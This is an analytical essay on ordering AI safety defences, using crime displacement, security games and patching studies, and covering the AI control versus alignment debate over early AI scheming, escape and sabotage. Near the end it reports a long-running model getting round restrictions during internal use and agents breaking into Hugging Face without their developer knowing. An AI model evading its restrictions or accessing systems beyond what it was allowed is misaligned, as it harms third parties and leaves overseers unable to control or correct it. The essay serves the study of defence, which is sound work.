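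The post's argument for expecting slop is that safety research is hard to check. In the discussion below it, Wentworth points out that AI systems do their most impressive work in areas where checking is easy, such as mathematics and programming competitions. Where checking is hard, training can reward answers that suit the evaluators' biases over correct ones. Wentworth accepts 2% to 20% as a sensible range for the chance that early AI will scheme successfully, but thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere.

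One commenter put invented numbers on the two stages. The early-stage risk is 10%, and the risk at the later stage, for a world that gets that far, is 99%. Spending a billion dollars on control cuts the first figure to 5%, while spending it on alignment cuts the second to 98%. Each sum roughly doubles the odds of surviving its stage. Humanity has to survive both, so the chances multiply:

| Spending | Early-stage risk | Later-stage risk | Chance of surviving both |
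|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 99% | 0.90% |
| Control only | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| Alignment only | 10% | 98% | 1.80% |
| Both | 5% | 98% | 1.90% |

The commenter concluded that both kinds of research deserve billions, and that the two-stage model is therefore not an argument against control. That follows if humanity's survival is worth enough. But the figures support Wentworth on priorities, because alignment work adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of survival, 18 times as much as the 0.05 points from control. The table also shows that each fix makes the other more valuable. Once alignment work has doubled the chance of surviving the later stage, control adds 0.10 points instead of 0.05.

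This is the Taeuber paradox again. With no spending, early scheming causes about a tenth of all the disasters, yet eliminating it completely would lower the total risk only from 99.1% to 99.0%. Nearly every world saved from the first danger succumbs to the second. The low value of control in this example thus comes mainly from the 99%, and a reader who thinks superintelligence less dangerous should value control more. With a later-stage risk of 50%, halving the early risk would gain 2.5 points, fifty times as much. (Doubling the odds at the later stage would gain 15 points, so alignment would still come out ahead, by 6 to 1.)

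Some of the disagreement is about these inputs. Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of AI control, replied that Wentworth's argument was a very unconvincing reason to give control less than, say, 20% of safety research effort. To Shlegeris, preventing early AI systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research seemed robustly good, though he admitted he had no detailed estimate of how much it mattered. Wentworth thinks scheming by early systems is either unlikely or fairly easy to deal with. For instance, simply reading a model's written reasoning might still catch it, or large numbers of AI systems might fail to cooperate in a plot. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two had identified their point of difference but hadn't argued it out. More evidence about how often capable models scheme, and how well they hide it, could narrow the disagreement.

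They could also agree on the size of each risk and differ on how much research can reduce it, which is the D in Keyfitz's test. One critic objected that no technical research could fix several of Wentworth's failures, such as leaders who never ask for safety work. Wentworth answered that deep technical understanding makes it easier for companies to coordinate and for regulators to write rules. Mark Xu's *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* argues that control is much more tractable than alignment, partly because organisations have long experience stopping insiders from stealing data. The commenter's example excludes this difference because the commenter assumed that a billion dollars doubles the odds in either field. For control to match alignment in that example, the same money would have to reduce early-stage risk by about 18 times as much,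 which is impossible because that risk is only 10 points.

Other replies challenge the model itself. The multiplication works even if the two stages aren't independent, as long as the later-stage risk is the risk for worlds that survive the early stage. But the calculation also assumes that spending on control leaves the later-stage risk at 99%, which many control researchers would reject. Shlegeris counts getting useful research out of scheming systems as part of control, and another reply suggested that slop is much harder to eliminate if the AI producing it is also scheming. If control lowered the later-stage risk even slightly, from 99% to 98.5%, the chance of surviving both stages would rise to 1.43%, a gain of over half a percentage point and about ten times the direct gain.

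Control could also make the later stage more dangerous. Some commenters feared that companies would use well-controlled AI to reach superintelligence sooner, or that preventing small disasters would remove warnings that might make people more careful. If the later-stage risk rose by just over 0.05 percentage points, the direct gain would be cancelled. Defenders of control replied that the worry about lost warnings applies equally to alignment research, and that catching an AI misbehaving would also be a warning and might persuade people to slow down.

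In this example, the side effects of control on the later stage matter far more than the early disasters it prevents. Whether those side effects are good or bad depends on whether controlled AI systems do safety research that people can trust, and on whether companies use the time gained to do more of it. We can't answer either question from Wentworth's estimate of how many disasters come from early scheming.

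## How often do attackers move to the routes left open?

In the weakest-link model, attackers always move to the best remaining route when one closes, while in the additive model they never move. Criminologists call this movement displacement and have studied it for decades, largely because critics of crime prevention kept objecting that burglars would just burgle somewhere else.

Let the displacement rate, d, be the number of extra successful attacks on other routes for each one that a fix prevents on the closed route. If all the attacks do equal harm, then

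net gain = gross gain × (1 − d)

If a fix prevents 100 thefts a year but causes 30 more elsewhere, the displacement rate d is 0.3 and the net reduction is 70 thefts. If d is 1, the fix doesn't change the total, and if d is above 1, total thefts rise. The rate can also be negative, because a fix sometimes reduces crime on routes it doesn't touch, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. For example, thieves may overestimate how far a new patrol reaches and avoid the next street as well.

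If the new attacks do more or less harm than the old ones, the formula needs another term, k, which is the average harm of a displaced attack divided by that of a prevented one:

net gain = gross gain × (1 − k × d)

Closing a route can reduce total harm even if every blocked attack moves to another route, just as a burglar who turns to shoplifting does less harm than before. But if the new attacks are twice as harmful as the old ones, closing the route increases total harm once more than half of the blocked attacks move.

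### Airport screening

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. An early study by the economist William Landes counted only hijackings, so it could not show whether the hijackers had turned to something else.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, modeled quarterly counts of several kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. Their model predicts the number of attacks of each kind from the numbers of every kind in earlier quarters. It also includes a variable for each policy that switches on when the policy begins, and its coefficient estimates how much the policy shifted each kind of attack. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and, as a spillover benefit, incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists,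 It's All About Resources*, Enders found that other attacks replaced hijackings one for one, which would put d at about 1.

Fortifying embassies similarly reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. According to NSF, the American science funding agency, Sandler concluded that the shift from attacking facilities to attacking people may have reduced the number of incidents but increased the human toll. If so, in the terms used above, d was below 1 but k was high enough to outweigh the drop in incidents.

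Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, pooled the evidence. They found more than 20,000 pieces of writing on terrorism, of which only seven evaluated a policy with even moderate rigour. Five of the seven covered airport security. The pooled results, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Outcome | Average change per period | Confidence interval |
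|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Other attacks | +6.75 | +3.68 to +9.82 |
| All findings together | −0.96 | −2.91 to +1.00 |

The value of d can't be calculated by dividing 6.75 by 6.25, which would give 1.08. Each figure is an average over separate findings, so the bottom row doesn't estimate the change in the total number of attacks. The categories also overlap, since one kidnapping may count both as a hostage-taking and as an event with deaths. Most of the studies used quarterly data, but one used monthly data. Lum and colleagues describe the pooling as illustrative and warn that the findings aren't independent.

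The underlying studies have limits too. Enders, Sandler and Cauley wrote four of the five between them, mostly from the same records. A variable that switches on in 1973 also picks up the effects of anything else that changed then. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime policies, notes that none of the studies covers the airport measures introduced since 2001. There is good evidence that screening stopped hijackings and reasonably good evidence that terrorists substituted other attacks, but the size of the substitution is uncertain.

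### Chip and PIN

British banks introduced chip cards with PINs in the mid-2000s. A chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, and a thief who steals a card usually doesn't know its PIN. Neither feature protects purchases made online, by phone or by post, where the buyer gives only the card details. The industry calls fraud on these purchases card-not-present fraud.

The table gives losses on British cards in millions of pounds. The figures for 2004 and 2005 come from Electronic Payments International, those for 2006 to 2010 from PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* (2011), those for 2011 from Finextra's *UK card fraud losses fall to 11-year low*, and the last two rows from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

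| Year | Card not present | Counterfeit | Lost or stolen | Stolen in the post | All card fraud | Of which abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 151 | 130 | 114 | 73 | 505 | – |
| 2005 | 183 | 97 | 89 | 40 | 439 | – |
| 2006 | 213 | 99 | 69 | 15 | 427 | 117 |
| 2007 | 291 | 144 | 56 | 10 | 535 | 208 |
| 2008 | 328 | 170 | 54 | 10 | 610 | 230 |
| 2009 | 266 | 81 | 48 | 7 | 440 | 123 |
| 2010 | 227 | 48 | 44 | 8 | 365 | 94 |
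| 2011 | 221 | 36 | 50 | – | 341 | 80 |
| 2016 | 432 | 37 | 96 | 13 | 618 | 200 |
| 2025 | 424 | 5 | 110 | 3 | 595 | 150 |

(The totals include identity theft, and the last column overlaps with the others.)

By 2008, fraud with lost or stolen cards had halved and fraud with cards stolen in the post had fallen by 86%. Counterfeiting fell at first and then rose well above its old level. Most of that rise was probably displacement. Criminals copied the details of British cards and used the copies in countries that hadn't yet adopted chips. *UK card fraud on the rise* reports that fraud abroad grew by 126% in a year, far more than growth in foreign travel could explain.

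The new system also made forgery easier, because criminals had more places to steal PINs once shops began accepting them (Anderson and Murdoch, 2014, *EMV*). Closing one route normally leads to more attempts on the others, but here the fix also made each attempt more likely to succeed. Fraud abroad then fell by more than half between 2008 and 2010, as other countries adopted chips and banks improved their detection tools.

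The rise in card-not-present fraud is harder to interpret, because online shopping was growing quickly anyway. Electronic Payments International reports that these losses rose by 243% between 2001 and 2008, while online shopping rose by 524%, from £6.6 billion to £41.2 billion. Losses per pound spent online therefore fell by about 45%, though this is a rough figure because the losses include phone and mail orders and the spending doesn't. Growth in shopping could account for the whole increase. That doesn't rule out displacement, since better security might have cut losses further if criminals hadn't moved online. APACS, the industry body that produced the figures, gave both explanations, according to ITPro's *Card-not-present fraud up 13 per cent*.

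A crude estimate of d divides the rise in card-not-present fraud by the combined fall in the three kinds that involve a physical card. From 2004 to 2006, card-not-present fraud rose by £62 million and the physical kinds fell by £135 million, which gives 0.46. The estimate depends heavily on the final year, since extending the period to 2008 gives 2.1 and extending it to 2010 gives 0.35. It is also uncertain how much fraud there would have been without the new cards. According to Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost £504 million in UK*, counterfeiting had grown by 17% in 2004, so it might well have kept growing without them. In that case the gross gain was larger than the recorded fall, and d was smaller.

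American data account better for the growth of online shopping because they give fraud as a share of spending. King (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*, reports that in-person card fraud fell from 12.2 to 9.3 cents per $100 between 2015 and 2016, just after the United States began adopting chip cards on a large scale, while fraud on remote purchases rose from 15.5 to 18.7 cents per $100. More online shopping can't by itself explain a higher rate, so this looks like fraud moving from in-person to remote purchases, although the figures cover only one year.

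In Britain, much but not all of the card fraud probably moved to the routes left open. Total losses in 2011 were about a third lower than in 2004, though other security measures contributed to the fall. Total losses have since risen in cash terms, but card fraud fell from 0.14% of spending in 2004 to 0.057% in 2025.

Later fixes also reduced how much criminals made from each fraud. Many banks now send customers a one-time code to confirm an online purchase, and criminals have responded by tricking customers into revealing the codes. UK Finance counts 3.2 million cases of card-not-present fraud in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2016. But the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132, so total losses barely changed. Counting only cases would therefore make it seem that the defences had failed.

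A rise on one route can have causes other than a fix on another. In 2025, British losses to scams that divert a payment from its intended recipient, such as by impersonating a bank, fell by about £21 million. Losses to scams involving fake sellers, investments and romances rose by about £113 million. Even if the entire recorded fall had shifted to these scams, displacement would explain less than a fifth of the rise. UK Finance adds that many of the investment and romance cases recorded in 2025 probably began in earlier years.

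### Reviews of crime prevention

Airports and bank cards are famous partly because criminals moved so visibly. A fairer test would include schemes where nothing much happened afterwards. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and street design. Many evaluations looked for more than one kind of displacement, which gave over 570 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and spillover benefits in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the breakdown:

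| What might change | Observations | Displacement | Spillover benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The 26% is the share of observations in which some displacement appeared, however small, not a displacement rate. To estimate the size of the displacement, Guerette and Bowers used 13 studies with enough data on neighbouring areas. When crime moved to those areas, the increase was on average smaller than the reduction the scheme achieved, so d was below 1.

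The near-equal totals also depend heavily on geography, since two-thirds of the spillover benefits involved nearby places. When observations about place are excluded, displacement appeared in 28% of the remaining observations and spillover benefits in 17%. These figures are more relevant to AI, because routes to an AI failure are more like different tactics or targets than neighbouring streets. For tactics alone, displacement was almost twice as common as spillover benefits, although this is based on only 11 cases against 6.

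Later meta-analyses of physical security measures and police operations have again found that nearby areas are at least as likely to benefit as to suffer. Their underlying studies partly overlap, and they provide little evidence on changes of tactics. In one scheme that did track tactics, blocking access to the backs of houses led burglars to enter more often from the front. The change took some time to appear, and burglary in the area still fell substantially.

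All these reviews may miss some displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that offenders may move to another police district, or to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. For the original review, two people read each evaluation and recorded whether its evidence was "consistent with" displacement, a loose standard that could overcount or undercount it. Still, the reviews rule out the claim that crime always moves.

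### What makes attackers move

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether offenders move to another target depends largely on how motivated they are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and how close those alternatives are. Career criminals and people funding an addiction are more likely to move than opportunists. A guest who steals a hotel's alarm clock, for example, is unlikely to look for another hotel where the clocks aren't fastened down. In one set of interviews, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Some took being stopped as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

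Whether attackers switch routes depends partly on their skills, even when they want money. After New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell and there was no sign that the robbers had turned to banks. Robbing a bank is a different and more dangerous crime. The mass cyberattackers who kept using old exploits were also avoiding the work of switching. By contrast, the terrorists in the airport studies had strong motives and could carry out several kinds of attack, and card fraudsters could use stolen details in more than one way.

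People who attack AI systems probably vary just as widely. Someone who asks a chatbot for forbidden material out of curiosity may give up after a refusal, and closing one route could even discourage that person from trying the rest. Someone determined to get help with a weapon has more reason to continue. Written instructions and software also let people do things they don't have the skills to do alone. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin warn that AI is lowering the barriers for fraudsters. If they are right, past displacement rates will tend to underestimate future ones.

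An AI system trying to cause harm would meet at least two of the three conditions for displacement. It may already know many techniques, and the alternatives may be on the same computer network. Whether it meets the third condition, motive, is uncertain. A system that oversteps its limits because a convenient shortcut was available is more like the hotel guest, and removing the shortcut may be enough, whereas a system that pursues a fixed goal across many tasks is more like the terrorist group. For a safety case, it seems sensible to assume d is close to 1 unless tests show otherwise, because the crime reviews cover few offenders of this kind.

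The risk of being exposed by a failed attempt could still deter such a system from switching routes, even if switching takes little work. The system may also not know which routes are closed. If each copy begins a task with no memory of earlier attempts, many copies could fail on the same closed route.

### Four routes and a random choice

In the four-route example, a fully informed attacker always chooses route A. Now suppose that an attacker knows which routes are open but not how hard they are, and picks one at random. The risk is the average of the open routes' success rates:

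R = (40 + 30 + 10 + 5) ÷ 4 = 21%

Closing route A leaves an average success rate of 15%, but closing route D leaves an average of 27%. Attempts through D usually failed, and closing it sends them to routes where they succeed more often.

| Route | Success rate | Risk after closing it | Gain if blocked attempts move | Gain if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 15.0% | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| B | 30% | 18.3% | 2.9 | 7.5 |
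| C | 10% | 25.0% | −3.8 | 2.5 |
| D | 5% | 26.7% | −5.4 | 1.3 |

With n open routes, the gain from closing route i is

(pᵢ − average p) ÷ (n − 1)

so a fix helps only if the route is more dangerous than average. Neither the weakest-link model nor the additive model allows a fix to raise the risk.

Every blocked attempt moves to another route in this example, but the displacement rate, d, depends on which route is closed. The quarter of attempts that used route A produced 10 percentage points of risk. When route A is closed, they spread over the other three routes and produce 3.75 points, so d is 0.375. If route D is closed instead, its attempts go from producing 1.25 points to producing 6.67, so d is 5.3. To work out d, a developer needs to know both how many attackers move and how well they do on the routes they move to.

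Closing D can still be worthwhile if enough attackers give up. It breaks even if 19% of the blocked attempts move to other routes (5 ÷ 26.7 = 0.19). Closing C breaks even at 40%, and closing B helps even if all the blocked attempts move.

The effect also depends on whether attackers can tell that a route is closed. If they don't notice that D is closed, a quarter of all attempts still go there and fail. The risk then falls from 21.25% to 20%, instead of rising to 27%.

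## Which route should be closed first?

A developer that knew the success rate on every route could use the models to choose the order. Under the weakest-link model, it would close the easiest route first, then the next easiest, and so on. Under the additive model, it would start with the fix that removes the most risk for the resources it requires. Real developers have only rough estimates, which they can revise when an attack reveals a weakness. They therefore have to decide which routes to close now, based on those estimates, and which to leave until an attack shows that they matter.

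### Waiting for the attacker

Böhme and Moore (2010) studied this choice in a model they call the iterated weakest link. Varian's weakest-link game has a single round, and theirs has many:

1. A defender owns an asset that faces n threats and can buy one defence against each.
2. The defender ranks the threats by how much it expects each attack to cost the attacker. It knows the price of every defence, but the true attack costs may differ from its estimates. A number σ sets how large the errors tend to be.
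3. In each round, the defender chooses which threats to defend against.
4. The attacker, who knows the true costs, picks the cheapest attack still open and carries it out only if it is profitable.
5. The defender sees which attack happened and can add a defence in the next round.

Errors in the estimates can put the threats in the wrong order. In one illustration, the defender has dealt with threats 1 and 2 and expects threat 3 to be the next cheapest for the attacker, but threat 4 is cheaper. Buying a defence against threat 3 would not stop an attack that uses threat 4.

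The worked example has 25 threats. The asset is worth $1 million and earns 5% a round, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack has an expected cost of $15,000, and each one after it costs $1,000 more than the last. The "static" defender can buy defences only once, while the "dynamic" defender can add more later.

| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
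| Static: number of defences | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Static: rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Static: return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | – | – |
| Dynamic: defences bought at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Dynamic: rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Dynamic: return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

Without uncertainty, 11 defences stop every attack that costs $25,000 or less. The cheapest remaining attack costs $26,000, which is more than it is worth to an attacker who gains only what the defender loses. Waiting makes no difference because the defender has nothing to learn.

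With moderate uncertainty (σ = 1), the static defender buys a twelfth defence as insurance and still suffers an attack in 2.4% of rounds. The dynamic defender starts with nine and suffers more attacks, but earns a much higher return. The table implies that the static defender spends about $18,600 a round on security and the dynamic defender about $15,400, so waiting saves about $3,200 a round and adds about $900 in losses.

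Part of the saving arises because defences interfere with each other, so each one added costs more than the last. The returns in the table fit a first defence that costs $1,000 a round and later ones that each cost $100 more than the one before. On those figures the twelfth defence costs $2,100, so it's worth finding out whether it is needed.

With high uncertainty (σ = 4 or more), a defender with only one chance to invest defends nothing and is attacked in every round. It doesn't invest because, whichever defences it bought, one of the remaining threats would probably be cheap to carry out. It can tolerate the attacks only because the asset earns $50,000 a round and an attack takes half of that. The dynamic defender does better by starting with a few defences and adding others where attacks occur.

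Böhme and Moore add that if defences require a large payment up front, a dynamic defender facing moderate uncertainty should buy more of them at the start. They also note that their model counts only the defender's own losses. Most of the harm from a serious AI failure would probably fall on people other than the developer, and a developer that ignored this harm would wait too long to add defences.

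### Defending only what attackers have used

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, considered a defender who does nothing until an attack comes. They draw a computer system as a network of steps that an attacker can take, such as moving from a web server to the database behind it. The defender divides a fixed budget B among the steps, and an attack costs the attacker

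cost = Σ d(e) / w(e)

where the sum runs over the steps e in the attack, d(e) is the budget on a step, and w(e) measures how hard that step is to defend. The defender begins with no knowledge and no defences. After each attack, it moves budget towards the steps that attackers have used most, favouring those that are easier to defend.

The main theorem compares this defender with a rival who knows the whole system from the start but must stick to one division of the budget. After T attacks, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds the average profit against any such rival by at most

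B × √(ln E / 2T) + B × (ln E + m) / T

E is the number of steps in the system and m is the average of 1/w(e). If there are 25 steps and every w(e) is 1, the gap is at most 17% of B after 100 attacks and 1.3% after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of attacks, even if the attacker can see exactly how the defender has divided the budget.

The reactive defender can also do better than a planner with poor information. Suppose an attacker can reach ten equally exposed targets, only one of which holds anything valuable. A planner who doesn't know which one spreads the budget evenly, so the valuable target gets a tenth of the protection it could have had. The reactive defender learns which target is valuable from the attacks. Similarly, a software company that discovers five equally severe flaws might put more work into the one attackers are using.

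The result depends on three stated conditions: no single attack is catastrophic, the defender can move its budget without penalty, and the defender can see the attacks. The cost formula adds a fourth, that each unit of budget makes a step somewhat more expensive for the attacker but no amount closes it. Barth and colleagues think this suits a manager allocating staff, but accept that a single patch is closer to all-or-nothing. The theorem also measures the attacker's profit, which may be far smaller than the harm done.

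For AI control, the first condition is the most worrying, because the first attack on any new step meets no defence. The same researchers say that a reactive approach is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks, since the defender has no "next round" in which to use what it has learned.

### Attackers who know the patching rule

Companies that run software face a similar problem every week, because they can't patch every known flaw at once. One reactive rule is to start with flaws that attackers have already used, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists in a public catalogue. A more proactive rule is to rank flaws by a severity score that is available when the flaw is published.

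Analysts often compare such rules by replaying a record of past attacks to see which rule would have left fewer machines exposed. In *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*, since revised, Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025) used synthetic data to test whether this works when attackers respond to the rule. In each simulated case, eight flaws appear during the first four of eight periods, and the defenders have a limited patching budget. An attacker who knows the rule decides which flaws are worth writing an exploit for.

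The study compared the rules in two ways. One was a replay of the attacks that would happen under an existing policy, which puts 80% of the budget into listed flaws. The other let the attacker choose again under each rule. The table shows which rule led to less loss, and by how many of the study's loss points.

| Cost of writing an exploit | Replay of past attacks | Attacker responds to the rule |
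|---|---|---|
| Low | Score first, by 36.7 | Score first, by 82.8 |
| Intermediate | Listed flaws first, by 23.3 | Score first, by 36.0 |
| High | Listed flaws first, by 47.2 | Listed flaws first, by 82.1 |

At the intermediate cost, patching listed flaws first does better than patching by score in the replay, by 3.0% of the loss under the existing policy. When the attacker can respond, patching by score does better, by 4.7%.

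The main reason is that the attacker writes fewer exploits when defenders patch by score, an average of 3.19 per case, against 3.68 when they patch listed flaws first. Defenders who patch by score repair the most harmful flaws before anyone has used them, so some exploits are no longer worth writing.

Jiang and colleagues explain the reversal with two flaws, a severe one that is never listed in the catalogue and a milder one that is. Under the existing policy, the attacker writes an exploit only for the milder flaw. A replay therefore contains only attacks on that flaw, and patching listed flaws first handles them better. But once defenders adopt that rule, they spend their budget on the milder flaw and leave the severe one exposed for longer, which makes it worth attacking too.

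The reversal occurs only under fairly narrow conditions. It appeared at 3 of the 21 cost levels tested, and at the intermediate cost it disappeared if the attacker could finish only one exploit per period. It also occurs only if attackers expect wide adoption of the new rule, and the ranking changes when expected adoption reaches about 43%. A single small company can probably rely on replay to judge its own losses. Because the costs and severity scores aren't calibrated to real data, the study can't show how often replay misleads people in practice.

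However, the cost of writing exploits may be falling. The study cites an OpenAI report that an automated audit of the Linux kernel produced working exploits for an average of $1,279 each. If that trend continues, more attackers will fit the table's top row, where both methods favour repairing severe flaws before anyone uses them. That advice assumes a reasonably accurate severity score. If the score is noisier, patching listed flaws first is the better choice over a wider range of costs.

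### Failures that can't be undone

Waiting looks attractive in Böhme and Moore's example partly because each attack costs only $25,000. At moderate uncertainty, waiting adds an attack in 3.7% of rounds and saves about $3,200 a round. If the attacks and both spending plans stayed the same, waiting would cost more than it saved once an attack cost more than about $87,000. An attack that destroyed the whole $1 million asset would far exceed that threshold and leave no later rounds in which to benefit from the savings.

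Theorems about learning have the same weakness. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most of them promise only a small *average* loss. This allows any number of costly mistakes, provided they become rare enough. When a mistake is irreparable, what matters is the chance of never making one, which is a product:

chance of no catastrophe = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)...(1 − r_T)

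Suppose r, the chance of catastrophe in each round given that none has happened yet, is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The learner has only a 1% chance of getting through 99 rounds without a catastrophe, even though the average r over those rounds is 4.2% and still falling. Barth and colleagues' guarantee is also an average. In the 25-step case, as the number of attacks rises from 100 to 10,000, the limit on the average gap falls from 17% to 1.3% of B, while the limit on the total gap grows from 17 to 131 times B.

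If the attacker always uses the easiest open route, waiting can show the developer which routes to close. In the four-route example, suppose the developer knows that the success rates are 40%, 30%, 10% and 5% but not which belongs to which route, and can close only two. If it waits, it sees an attempt on A and closes A, then sees an attempt on B and closes B. Every later attempt has a 10% chance of success. If it instead closes two routes at random at the start, every attempt has an average 32% chance of success.

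When failures are repairable, waiting leads to fewer of them on average from the third attempt onwards. But there is a 58% chance that at least one of the first two attempts succeeds. If one success is final, the chances of getting through ten attempts are:

| Plan | Chance of no failure in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Close two routes at random | 7% |
| Close two after watching real attempts | 18% |
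| Close two after finding them in safe tests | 35% |
| Close all four before starting | 100% |

When failures are irreversible, information from real attempts is still more useful than guesses, but it's much better to get it from a red team working on an isolated copy, where a successful attack does no harm. Even then, the 10% risk left on route C adds up to a 65% chance of failure over ten attempts, so a budget that is adequate for repairable failures may be far too small when failures are permanent.

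A learner needs some outside source of knowledge in any case, because if it can learn about an action only by trying it, it can't tell in advance whether an untried action will be wonderful or disastrous. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the learner ask a mentor. They prove that in general a learner that rarely asks is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. If the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn, and advice carries over between similar situations, the learner can ask less and less often while its total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, falls to zero. Human reviewers or a red team might act as the mentor for an AI system, provided they can recognise a dangerous action.

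Another possibility is not to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner with no mentor that can either carry out a task or abstain. Abstaining always scores zero, while acting can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. They show that always acting in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can make the expected loss infinite. Their method acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and cautiously widens that range. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no method can learn safely, and it is best to keep abstaining.

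An AI developer can abstain by withholding a model or refusing it access to some machine, which keeps a route from opening. Böhme and Moore's defender doesn't have this option. If it is highly uncertain and can invest only once, its best response is to leave the asset undefended and accept the attacks. A developer with the same poor information who faces a possible permanent failure has good reason to delay instead. Delaying means giving up the benefits of using the system, a loss that Liaw and Plaut's score of zero for abstaining doesn't show because they measure every other outcome against abstaining.

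### Learning from deployment

AI companies rely on waiting to some extent. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems in stages and learning from how people use them. The argument is that AI improves gradually, so experience with one system helps make the next one safe. The same document lists "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible harms and says the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the document favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025).

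OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a good example of this approach working. During limited internal use, a model that could work alone for very long periods got round restrictions in ways that the company's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI reran the model in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity.

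Rerunning the model in situations from old failures is better than replaying a fixed record, because the model could respond to the new safeguards. But the test provides little evidence about routes that the model hadn't yet tried. The approach also worked because staff noticed the failures and could repair the damage.

A developer can't take either for granted. In July 2026, the month OpenAI published that account, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know they were doing it. A developer can't close a route in response to an attack it hasn't seen. In the ten-attempt example, the plan that waits for real attempts has an 18% chance of avoiding failure if the developer notices the attempts that fail. If it notices none of them, route A stays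 open and the chance drops to 0.6%.

The order in which to close routes therefore depends on more than their success rates. Suppose that failures on A and C are visible and repairable, failures on B leave no trace, and a failure on D is permanent. If all four did equal, repairable harm, the weakest-link order would be A, B, C, D. A better order now is probably:

1. Close D before the system goes into use, although attempts on it succeed only 5% of the time. Once a failure on D does more than eight times as much harm as one on A, D has the highest expected harm per attempt, and an attacker who wants to cause damage will prefer it.
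2. Close B, or install a monitor that makes attempts on it visible. Until then, the absence of recorded attacks on B is no reason to leave it for later.
3. Close A, which is the easiest of the visible routes.
4. Leave C until attacks or tests suggest that the 10% estimate is too low, if its failures are cheap enough to repair.

The first step is harder if several routes lead to permanent harm. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that a society facing many possible catastrophes shouldn't necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one alone would be worth its cost. In the weakest-link model, by contrast, two fixes that are worthless separately can be valuable together. In both cases, a developer has to compare whole sets of fixes, because judging each fix separately can result in too many or too few.

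## Does fixing flaws one by one ever run out of flaws?

Choosing which route to close first requires a list of routes. In ordinary software, every flaw that lets an attacker in is a separate route, and developers know only some of them. Developers and attackers both search for the rest, but they don't necessarily find the same ones. A fix stops an attack only if the attacker knew about that flaw, or would have found it, and has no other flaw to use.

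Suppose a program has 100 equally findable flaws and an attacker knows five of them at random. The developer doesn't know which five and fixes flaws in random order. After k fixes, the chance that the attacker still has a way in is

1 − (k/100) × ((k−1)/99) × ((k−2)/98) × ((k−3)/97) × ((k−4)/96)

| Flaws fixed | Chance the attacker still has a way in | Gain from the next fix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 points |
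| 50 | 97% | 0.3 |
| 75 | 77% | 1.6 |
| 90 | 42% | 3.4 |
| 99 | 5% | 5.0 |

Each fix has a 5% chance of closing a flaw the attacker knew. If the attacker knew the 50th flaw to be fixed, the chance that the developer has already closed the other four is only 5.6%, so the 50th fix gains 5% of 5.6%, or 0.28 percentage points. If the attacker knew only one flaw, every fix would gain one percentage point.

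The example assumes that the two sides search independently. If some flaws are much easier to find, both sides will tend to find those first. If they find flaws in exactly the same order, five fixes shut the attacker out. The value of fixing flaws depends on how fast the stock of flaws shrinks and how often the two sides find the same one.

### Does the stock shrink?

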